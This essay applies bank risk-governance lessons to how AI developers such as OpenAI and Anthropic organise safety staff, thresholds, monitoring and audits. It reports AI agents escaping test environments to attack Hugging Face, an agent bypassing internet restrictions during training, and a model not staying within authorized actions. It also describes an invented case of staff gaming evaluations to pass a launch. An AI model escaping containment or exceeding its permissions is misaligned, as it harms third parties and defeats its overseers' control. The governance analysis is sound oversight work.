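Elizabeth Sheedy and Barbara Griffin of Macquarie University in Australia surveyed employees instead of directors. Their paper, *Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior* (2018), covers seven large Australian and Canadian banks that looked similar from outside and had adopted what outsiders would consider best practice. An index like Ellul and Yerramilli's would probably have shown little difference between them.

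Staff generally thought the banks' formal structures worked, except for pay. But risk culture, meaning staff's shared sense of how much priority the bank really gives to managing risk, varied significantly between banks, and also between countries and between business units of the same bank. The weakest aspect was what Sheedy and Griffin call avoidance, the perception that people ignore, play down or excuse risk issues and policy breaches. Senior leaders had a more favorable view of the culture than their staff did, and typically did not know how widespread avoidance was.

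Where staff reported both a good culture and effective structures, they also reported more desirable and less undesirable behaviour. Both sets of answers came from the same people at the same time, and Sheedy and Griffin do not claim that one caused the other. Employees who like their bank may give it good marks on everything. The differences between units still show that a single verdict on a whole bank can be wrong about the desk that loses money.

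A director can repeat this exercise with an anonymous survey that asks whether people excuse breaches, and compare the answers by unit and seniority. A large gap between executives' and junior staff's answers is itself a warning. Outsiders rarely see such surveys, though a supervisor can ask for them.

### What an outsider can infer from structure

Outsiders can learn most from a bank's formal structure when something basic is missing. In 1994 only 40% of the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a CRO or an equivalent, so having one distinguished some banks from others. By 2008 all of them had one, and outsiders could no longer use its presence to judge which banks were safer. A bank without one would be very unusual today, which is why the vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank was worth noticing.

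Beyond the basics, the most useful public facts are probably whether any independent members of the risk committee have worked in finance, and whether the bank adopted its arrangements before it had to. Even these should change an outsider's opinion only a little. By Ellul and Yerramilli's estimates, a much better score on their index would reduce the fall on an average bad day from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. The records of objections, limits and departures still matter when a bank scores well, because the index doesn't measure whether anyone listened to the CRO.

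Judging a bank also takes weaker statistical evidence than changing one. A journalist or depositor can treat a strong, voluntary risk committee as a sign of a careful board, even if the committee does nothing. A supervisor who imposes the same committee on a careless board may not make the board more careful. If the OCC releases about 30 banks from its standards, as it has proposed, those banks will choose which protections to keep. Outsiders could learn more from those choices than they do now from the banks' compliance.

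## Turn the warning signs into questions for an AI developer

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, choose most of their own protections. Several publish a safety framework, a policy that defines which model capabilities count as dangerous and sets out what the company must do when a model reaches them. A framework might set one threshold for helping someone make a biological weapon and another for breaking into computer networks. Safety staff test each new model against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company has to add safeguards, restrict who can use the model, or hold it back.

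An AI developer's closest equivalent to a bank's risk limit is a threshold, and its closest equivalent to a risk function is its safety staff. The bank cases therefore suggest six questions.

| Question | Bank case | Counterpart at an AI developer | Evidence that would answer it | Can an outsider see it? | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an objection reach the person who decides? | Lehman's directors may never have heard the CRO's lower figure | A safety warning stops at the head of product | The warning, its date and recipients, and the minutes of the launch decision | No, unless someone leaks it | The decider heard the objection and rejected it |
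| Does a broken limit lead to less risk or a higher limit? | Lehman raised its limit by 74% in a year | The company rewrites a threshold after a model reaches it | Old and new frameworks, and the date of the test | Partly, if the company publishes both versions | The company corrected the threshold because the test was wrong |
| Does the function use its powers? | Credit Suisse never used its right to raise Archegos's margin at three days' notice | Safety staff can delay a launch but never do | Launch plans before and after the safety review | Rarely | Staff fixed the problems early, so they had nothing to delay |
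| What happened to the last person who objected? | HBOS and MF Global replaced theirs | A safety researcher objects, then leaves or changes jobs | Names of past objectors, with their current posts and pay | Partly: departures are often public, the reasons seldom | The person had a better offer |
| Does someone with standing and staff fill the post? | SVB had no working CRO for eight months | The head of safety's post is empty, junior or short of computing power | Reporting line, headcount and computing budget | Partly: the name and title | A short gap during a careful search |
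| Who controls the measurement? | JPMorgan's new model halved the reported risk | The team that wants to launch picks or changes the tests | Who wrote and ran the tests, and scores under the old and new versions | Partly, from published test results | The old test had become too easy or its answers had leaked |

A published framework may not show whether a company changed a threshold to correct a fault or to let a new model pass, but the order of events usually does. A company that found the fault before testing the new model has a good defence. One that found it afterwards should be able to show that the correction also changes the scores of older models, which were not awaiting launch.

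### Where the comparison with banks weakens

Banks measure most of their risks in money. Staff can add up the exposures of five desks, compare the total with the bank's capital, and report that a desk is at 123% of its limit. AI developers have no agreed unit for risk. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for them, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a developer express a risk as a word such as "moderate", a cell in a grid of likelihood and harm, or a range of probabilities. Nobody can add up five moderate risks, or tell whether one company's "high" is worse than another's.

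The harm also falls on different people. When a bank takes too much risk, its shareholders lose money first, but if a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the damage is outside the company. Jonas Schuett (2022) observed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that risk teams at large technology companies mostly worried about lawsuits and reputation. If such a company has a chief risk officer, an outsider should check whether that person has any say over model launches.

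Safety staff often help to build the model they judge. Some train it to refuse dangerous requests and then test whether it does. Schuett (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often run its evaluations too, and that they have strong incentives to launch quickly. He was referring to checks during training. Before a launch, a separate team may run its own tests with questions the developers have not seen, and some companies also bring in outside testers. So an outsider should ask who ran the last test before launch, rather than who ran most of the tests.

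A company may also release models faster than anyone can review them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, use 2024 data to estimate that major releases are roughly 110 days apart. A rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, about two-fifths to half of that gap, and an annual audit would miss about three releases. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, wrote that the company was not achieving "the level of care that I believe is needed" as it went from launch to launch, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

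Robinson's warning followed incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems. A bank takes on a risk when it signs a deal, but a model can do harm while its makers are still testing it. A review just before launch may come too late, so the questions also apply to decisions about training a model and using it inside the company.

Finally, no regulator has to approve an AI developer's removal of its head of safety. Banks are only a little better protected, since the EU's rule requires consent from the supervisory side of the board, not from a regulator. But a bank examiner can read the minutes and talk privately to the person who left. The United States has no real equivalent for AI. The small government body that assesses new models had no permanent leader in November 2026, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to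 the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

### Inside the research teams or apart from them

AI developers disagree about where safety staff should sit. Safety staff who work inside the research teams can learn of a dangerous capability while the model is still training and easy to change. They know the model well because they work on it. Researchers are probably also more willing to listen to a colleague than to a reviewer who arrives at the end. And some safety work is research, so it makes little sense to do it elsewhere.

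A separate risk function can miss a lot. At Credit Suisse, the independent staff saw only totals for Archegos, and at HBOS, group risk staff checked loans only after approval. Schuett reports a similar criticism, that risk functions in general may not realize they see only what the business chooses to show them.

The argument for separating risk staff from the business is that people object more freely to someone who doesn't control their work, pay or promotion. The risk team inside Credit Suisse's business had better information than the independent risk staff and did less with it. The risk staff inside JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office are usually said to have deferred to its head.

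Where staff sit may matter less for the biggest decisions. Lehman's market risk managers worked on the trading floors, but senior executives several levels above them chose to raise the firm's risk limits. An AI developer's chief executive who has promised investors a launch date is in a similar position to those executives, and having a well-informed researcher nearby will not change that.

The bank cases favour having people outside research judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Engineers who build safeguards can stay in research, but the people who make that judgement need a different boss and the right to see every test result. Otherwise, an executive who runs both research and safety would be judging their own launch. OpenAI has had one executive in charge of both since it merged them in July 2026, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan,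 2026). Separation alone is not enough, because Credit Suisse's credit risk staff were formally independent when they requested a $900 million cap for Archegos.

### Three lines and an internal audit function

Schuett proposed in 2022 that AI companies adopt the three lines of defense that banks use. Research leads and product managers would manage the risks of their own models and answer to the chief technology or scientific officer. A risk team under a chief risk officer would support and challenge these managers, with help from the legal and compliance staff. Internal audit would check both groups and report to the board.

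He thought companies arguably should not give the second job to their existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. This advice would be hard to follow at a company where only the safety team understands the tests. It would have to hire risk officers and teach them about AI, or move some researchers out of the safety team and accept that they will know less about the next model.

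Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the three lines model reduces risk. He noted that the model had not prevented past scandals, though firms may have implemented it badly. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those in finance said they had adopted it. Credit Suisse also had three lines when Archegos defaulted.

His later article focuses on internal audit. The head of audit tells the board how far to trust the CRO's account of how much risk the company is taking. At an AI developer, auditors could look for dangerous capabilities that nobody had tested for, challenge convenient interpretations of test results, and sit in on meetings to see whether staff follow the safety framework or treat it as a formality. Employees who feared retaliation could also take their concerns to the auditors, who would report to the board.

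Schuett admits that auditors would annoy people and could delay a launch by weeks or months. Few candidates know both auditing and AI, and the benefits depend heavily on who gets the job. His most serious concern is that senior managers may capture the audit function, since they often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. He also recommends using outside auditors and testers, and thinks regulation will eventually be necessary.

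Auditors at Lehman, Credit Suisse and SVB all found serious weaknesses well before the losses, but the firms were slow to act on them, so executives had little need to control the auditors. A board that sets up an audit function at an AI developer should also ask at every meeting which of the latest findings are still open and who is responsible for resolving them.

### Commitment 8 of the EU's code

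The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. Companies can meet these duties by following the code of practice or in some other suitable way, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that Meta declined to sign.

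Commitment 8 of the safety chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts, which closely resemble a bank's three lines with a board above them:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages these risks.
- The executives who run research and product development own the risks their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a CRO, monitors the process and carries out risk assessments. This person must not also be responsible for research or product development.
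- A head of internal audit, or someone equivalent, tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It should promote a healthy risk culture, and one suggested sign of this is that staff say in an anonymous survey that they are comfortable raising concerns.

Commitment 8 is weaker than it first appears, partly because a company may replace the four-part arrangement with another if it can justify the choice. Small companies don't have to separate the monitoring executive from research. The commitment gives that executive no express right to take a disagreement to the board and no protection from dismissal, while the OCC's standards give a bank's CRO both. The code also lists an absence of retaliation as a sign of a healthy culture, but the wording concerns people who give information to the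 authorities. It would not clearly have covered Antoncic and Roseman, who objected inside their firms.

Gomez and colleagues wrote their December 2025 paper to help companies carry out the audit part. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance, including who approves launches and who can override an objection. Governance audits are the cheapest and go out of date slowest, and auditors could use minutes and interviews to answer most of the six questions. But a company can have sound committees and still fail in practice. Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017, had risk registers and incident policies but had not patched known weaknesses. To find out who controls the measurement, auditors would need the test results and the code that produced them.

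That creates a security problem, because leaked test results or model files could help an attacker. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and limits what each of them can see. When a company withholds technical evidence, they think its auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why. An entirely internal team may look as if the company is checking its own work, and staff who helped to design a safeguard should wait before auditing it. A company can also start with outsiders and build its own team later, as the British bank Monzo did between 2018 and 2024.

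### Nine days before launch

Cedar is an invented AI developer that has signed the code. Under its framework, a model reaches the threshold if it succeeds in at least half of 40 simulated break-ins to company networks. Cedar may then release it only to vetted customers until it has built stronger monitoring, which takes six weeks. Nine days before a public launch, the safety team reports that the new model has succeeded in 23 of the 40. The product team expects $5 million a day from the launch, so a six-week delay would cost $210 million, and the safety team has no dollar figure to compare with that.

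The same evening, the head of safety emails the objection to the chief executive, who decides on launches, and copies in the chair of the board's safety committee. The chief executive has time to act on it. If the objection had gone to the head of product, who promised to raise it at a meeting on the eighth day, the minutes would still have recorded a discussion, but it would have come too late to make much difference.

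Product engineers then check the 23 successes and find seven in which a stray file gave away the answer. Without them, the score is 16 out of 33, or 48%, just under the threshold. That might be a fair correction, but the engineers checked only the results they wanted to change. A safety evaluator checks the 17 failures and finds three in which the target server was down, so no model could have succeeded. Excluding those as well makes the score 16 out of 30, or 53%.

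Thirty tasks is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed on at least 16 of them nearly one time in four. The code requires Cedar to allow a safety margin for this uncertainty. It also treats 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most evaluations, and Cedar has at most seven left.

The head of research proposes raising the threshold to 60%, arguing that real networks are harder to break into than simulated ones. This may be true, but it was equally true when Cedar chose 50%. Cedar would have to log the change and the reason for it, and give the EU's AI Office the new framework within five business days of approving it. The code also requires a company to have its framework approved two weeks before a launch, though it is unclear whether this rule covers later changes. The chief executive could ask whether anyone would have proposed 60% if the model had scored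 40%.

Cedar's framework allows the head of safety to delay any launch by 30 days. Nobody has used this power, although Cedar mentions it whenever customers ask about safety. The head of safety could use it now, or offer to withdraw the objection if Cedar launches on time to vetted customers only. If the head of safety waited for the chief executive to decide, the power would remain untested, like Credit Suisse's right to demand more margin.

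The safety team's position makes objecting harder. Two of its five evaluators are on loan to the launch team, and the head of research controls the computing time the team needs to repeat the tests. Everyone on the team remembers that the deputy head of safety objected to another launch in the spring and moved to a policy job a month later. The deputy may have asked for the move in January, but the evaluators haven't seen the emails that would show this.

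Suppose the chief executive accepts the 60% threshold and launches to everyone on schedule. The AI Office receives a report on the model by launch day, or a shorter interim report if it agrees to wait up to 15 business days for the full one. Cedar must explain in the report why it considers the risk acceptable and how it decided, but the code does not expressly require it to include the head of safety's objection. The public may get a summary with the sensitive parts removed. Cedar must also keep records of its key decisions and hand them over on request, so the AI Office could find the email, but only if it had a reason to ask.

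## Apply the questions to OpenAI

The head of safety at the invented company Cedar could delay a launch by 30 days, but OpenAI's safety staff have no such formal power. Even so, since July 2026 OpenAI has paused training runs and held back a new model over safety concerns. In the two years before that, it dissolved at least two safety teams and lost several of its safety leaders.

### Who may overrule whom

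OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The latest published version seems to be the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Under that version, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it creates a danger with no ready precedent, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

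| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | Review test results and safeguards, and recommend what to do about a launch | The company's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, chooses the chair, and can decide without the group |
| Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Make all final decisions, including launches | The board can reverse them |
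| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Review decisions and demand reports | OpenAI does not promise to tell the committee when the leadership rejects the group's advice |

OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it can't block a decision by withholding its advice. Members who object to a launch also need the same executives to reappoint them within the year. OpenAI's directors can reverse a launch, but they may never hear that anyone opposed it, because the framework has no equivalent of the OCC's duty to report disagreements to the board.

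OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasons, and to give employees a summary of the test results and the group's advice if they ask. If it keeps these promises, an override should leave more evidence than Lehman's did.

### Departures and a merger

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on long-term risks from AI. He wrote that the company's safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, 2024). The same week, Wired reported that OpenAI had disbanded his team. After more safety researchers left that summer, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial.

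OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, kept changing leaders. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, led it from 2023 until mid-2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). A later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down to become an intern on a healthcare team. The newsletter Obsolete reported him saying he had drifted away from hands-on work since becoming a manager in 2009. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal then chaired.

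In February 2026 OpenAI ended its Mission Alignment team and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Gizmodo. He resigned in early July. Within days, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving too.

Heidecke's departure followed a reorganization, which chief research officer Mark Chen described in a memo that WIRED saw. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, previously head of alignment and now vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would become interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Stan noted that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research lead once before in the previous two years.

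Chen's stated reason was that the demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often. Involving safety staff earlier makes sense if they have less time between training and release. But a faster schedule also puts more pressure on the executive who now answers for both research and safety.

### The attack on Hugging Face

WIRED's report came out on 10 July. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and had escaped their isolated test environment. Nearly 700 of them joined the attack, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical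 Report* (2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

The merger came a day before the attack began, so it was not a response to the attack and is unlikely to have caused it. But the first condition of effective independence is that safety staff learn of a danger while they can still act, and OpenAI's did not. This could happen without anyone sidelining them. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring did not then cover every run in which models used tools.

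Staff later replayed the agents' recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have been enough time to stop them. But the replay was an easy test because the engineers who built the new system knew what had happened.

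### The dispute over the preparedness team

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that this was part of a "streamlining process" before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and that chief executive Sam Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests".

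OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", a spokesperson told The Next Web (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing the first version of her article.

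The two accounts agree that different people now own different subjects, but it is unclear whether any team still looks at all of them together. This matters because dangerous capabilities can combine. In its framework, OpenAI warns that a model that is good at hacking and can also work alone for long periods might get past isolation and monitoring, and so weaken OpenAI's control of every other risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something close to this. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could look for such combinations, but a bank would normally make someone responsible for adding up its risks.

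The change apparently did not break OpenAI's own rules. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI assigned the preparedness team to test models, monitor risks and send the Safety Advisory Group regular reports with recommendations. The 2025 version still requires reports on each model, but OpenAI no longer names the team that must write them.

### Two pauses and a model held back

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let work resume case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on the latest models it meant to release.

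A second problem arose during those weeks, when OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in an unreleased model called Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

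Later that month, another agent reached the live internet during training by using a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

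OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). On 1 September it had described the first Astra as its most aligned model to date. That gave its managers an easy argument for trusting a newer version, but they did not rely on that argument.

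These decisions cost more than a company would need to spend just to look careful. OpenAI estimates that monitoring now takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, or about $20 million for every $100 million of computing that its monitored models use.

### Whether safety staff can gain influence while losing separation

OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September use "we" to explain its decisions and never mention the Safety Advisory Group. Glaese and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both spoke publicly about the August changes. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese said researchers would have to wait until their training runs met the new requirements: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads."

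Glaese's statement is the best evidence in favor of the merger. Glaese had authority over both safety and research, whereas a separate head of safety would have had to persuade the head of research to stop the runs, or the chief executive to overrule the head of research. Safety staff also became involved earlier. OpenAI used to concentrate its checks on releases, but it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that a company should have to document a model's safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run.

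So safety staff can gain influence while losing separation, and at OpenAI they probably did. But that influence may last only as long as Glaese and the executives above her agree with them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if Jain wanted to stop a run and Glaese wanted to continue it. The August pause is not evidence either way, because there is no sign that Jain and Glaese disagreed.

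The timing also makes the pauses weaker evidence than they seem. Most firms become careful after a public failure. Credit Suisse did after Malachite, but OpenAI went further by stopping work instead of only discussing it. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than the August pause, because it followed OpenAI's own tests of the model and there is no report that it had harmed anyone.

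### Objections and limits

In the six answers below, "documented" means the answer rests on OpenAI's own publications, a named person's statement or a memo that reporters saw. "Reported" means it rests on press accounts that name no source.

Does an objection reach the person who decides? The Safety Advisory Group has a documented route for sending recommendations to the chief executive or a designated deputy, but whether any objection has reached either of them is unknown. In a November post, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about safeguards "may be reviewed" with the group, although its framework calls for the group to review every major launch. The wording may be loose, because the post also covers everyday steps in research. A director should still ask which decisions no longer go to the group and request a list of the recommendations that the leadership has rejected.

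Does a broken limit lead to less risk or to a higher limit? The documented answer is mixed. OpenAI did not raise the limit. It described the Critical threshold for hacking in September 2026 in almost the same words as in April 2025, and then announced that its model had reached that threshold. Lehman's managers never did anything similar with their firm-wide limit.

But OpenAI did not follow the response its framework prescribes very closely. The framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The 2025 version gives examples of safeguards only for High models. OpenAI nevertheless continued some training and testing of Astra in August under stricter security. It released Astra 27 days after first saying the model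 might be Critical, apparently before finishing the update.

OpenAI could reply that it did specify the safeguards during August, and that it had not confirmed the Critical rating until 1 September. The second point is weak because OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators in California and the European Union, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that practice, Astra counted as Critical from 7 August.

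OpenAI wrote the standard while it was deciding whether Astra met it. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that tried to trick it, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and other safeguards should catch some of the requests Astra doesn't refuse. But OpenAI had not published a required figure beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% is enough.

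The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

### Powers and people

Does the function use its powers? This is documented for individual training runs. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Credit Suisse did not use its right to demand more margin, partly because someone had to choose to upset a client. OpenAI's rule makes stopping the default, so a worried employee does not have to win an argument first. The handling of the escape in September suggests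 that the new system works.

For decisions about releases, the answer is unknown. OpenAI has confirmed that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but has not said who proposed this. Jain's staff may have insisted on it, or the research leaders may have reached the same view from the same results. Only the first would show that the safety function influenced the decision despite resistance.

What happened to the last person who objected? The departures are documented, but the reasons for them are mostly unknown. Infobae reports that Robinson, the former lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in early October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic about what he called the company's broken culture. Leike also resigned before criticizing OpenAI in public. Neither case shows that the company punishes objectors, since both men chose to leave.

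The similarity between their complaints is more informative. Leike, who ran a research team in 2024, and Robinson, who wrote reports for launches in 2026, both concluded that OpenAI was putting products ahead of care. As with the two risk chiefs at Washington Mutual, OpenAI can't easily attribute the complaints to one difficult person.

The other departures are less informative. Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal all left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Four exits in about six weeks is a lot, but OpenAI was also replacing senior executives outside safety. None of the four is known to have opposed a particular decision. A director could find out whether any of them did by asking what each had recommended in the previous six months.

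Madry's return counts in OpenAI's favour, because firms that want a quiet safety function don't usually ask a former head of catastrophic risk to come back. He left in May 2026 to work on making AI more useful, and returned in October, at Pachocki's request, to work on safety. He wrote that AI progress had since entered a different phase, in which solving the safety problems of more capable systems had to become a central priority.

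### The post and the tests

Does someone with standing and staff fill the post? Someone does fill it: Jain was interim head in July, and by August OpenAI's spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety". Her standing is less clear. She reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in aidatumpoint, a little-known writer's newsletter. If that is right, at least two people stand between her and the chief executive, more than stood between Antoncic and the chief executive at Lehman.

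The status of OpenAI's head of preparedness is unclear. The Frontier Governance Framework lists the post separately from the head of safety systems, but the OpenAI spokesperson's statement in August did not mention it. It is also unclear how Jain and Madry divide their authority. Altman thanked Madry for agreeing to take charge of the safety challenges ahead, and Madry works with the chief scientist, not under Jain.

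OpenAI may also need another executive to satisfy the EU's code of practice, because Glaese is responsible for research and so could not normally fill the monitoring role in Commitment 8. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI assigns responsibility to two of its companies and names no individual. The published framework is only a summary, and the full version that regulators receive may be more specific. The number of safety staff is unknown.

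Who controls the measurement? Documents show that OpenAI designs and runs most of the tests itself, and that the people running them report to an executive who is also responsible for research. The framework also lets staff weigh the scores against other evidence, so a bad score alone does not determine the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may ask for outside opinions but does not have to.

With Astra, at least, staff used this freedom cautiously. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether it can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff suspected that Astra had seen some of the problems during training. That would have been a convenient reason to dismiss the score, but they built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI rated it Critical.

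Outsiders now have some access as well. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

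Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic, which had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the four choices of evaluator but argues that OpenAI's terms fall short of that promise. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction on publishing matters especially for judging a safety function, because an assessor would probably learn more from staff than from test results about whether managers had ignored an objection.

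## Apply the questions to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to give safety more weight, publishes the most detail of these four companies. It has issued at least eight versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Anthropic (2026) explains the revisions on its policy page and posts marked-up copies of the smaller ones, so outsiders can follow how its limits changed, which they can rarely do at a bank.

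### Who can refuse at Anthropic

Anthropic's main internal check is the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, this officer and the chief executive give final approval to the company's risk reports, according to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*. The approved reports then go to the board with the reviewers' feedback. A reviewer's objection should therefore reach the directors even if the chief executive rejects it. OpenAI does not promise this.

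If approval requires both signatures, the officer can refuse, and the chief executive could get round the refusal only by changing the policy or replacing the officer. So it matters who holds the post. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, still lists the chief science officer among those who can veto a big advance in capabilities.

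Anthropic's risk officer is also its chief scientist, so he judges the risks of the company's own research, a conflict like Goldfarb's at Lehman. He would also normally answer to the chief executive, so refusing would mean saying no to his boss. But he is a co-founder with a stake worth billions, which makes him much harder to push out than Antoncic was.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that is meant to protect the company's public mission, has some formal powers of its own.

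| What the Trust can do | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Appoint four of the seven directors | All seven co-founders, with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the Trust |
| Approve or refuse, along with the board, when a decision to go ahead rests partly on what competitors have already released | Someone at the company has to classify the decision that way first |
| Request an outside review of a risk report, and approve the reviewers | The reviewers start from a report that the company wrote |
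| Receive regular briefings | The company's staff prepare them |

The first row comes from an NPR report, reposted by HeadTopics as *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over a safety decision, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Any one founder can block this, so it would be hard to do quickly. But the founders and staff all own shares, and when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares. Those who judge a launch at Anthropic may therefore lose money by delaying it, a conflict that the Federal Reserve's rule on CRO pay tries to prevent at banks.

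### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic said it would delay potentially dangerous development until it had adequate safeguards. This commitment was somewhat flexible even before the company rewrote the policy. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic allowed for a model that needed stronger safeguards than it could put in place immediately, and promised to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

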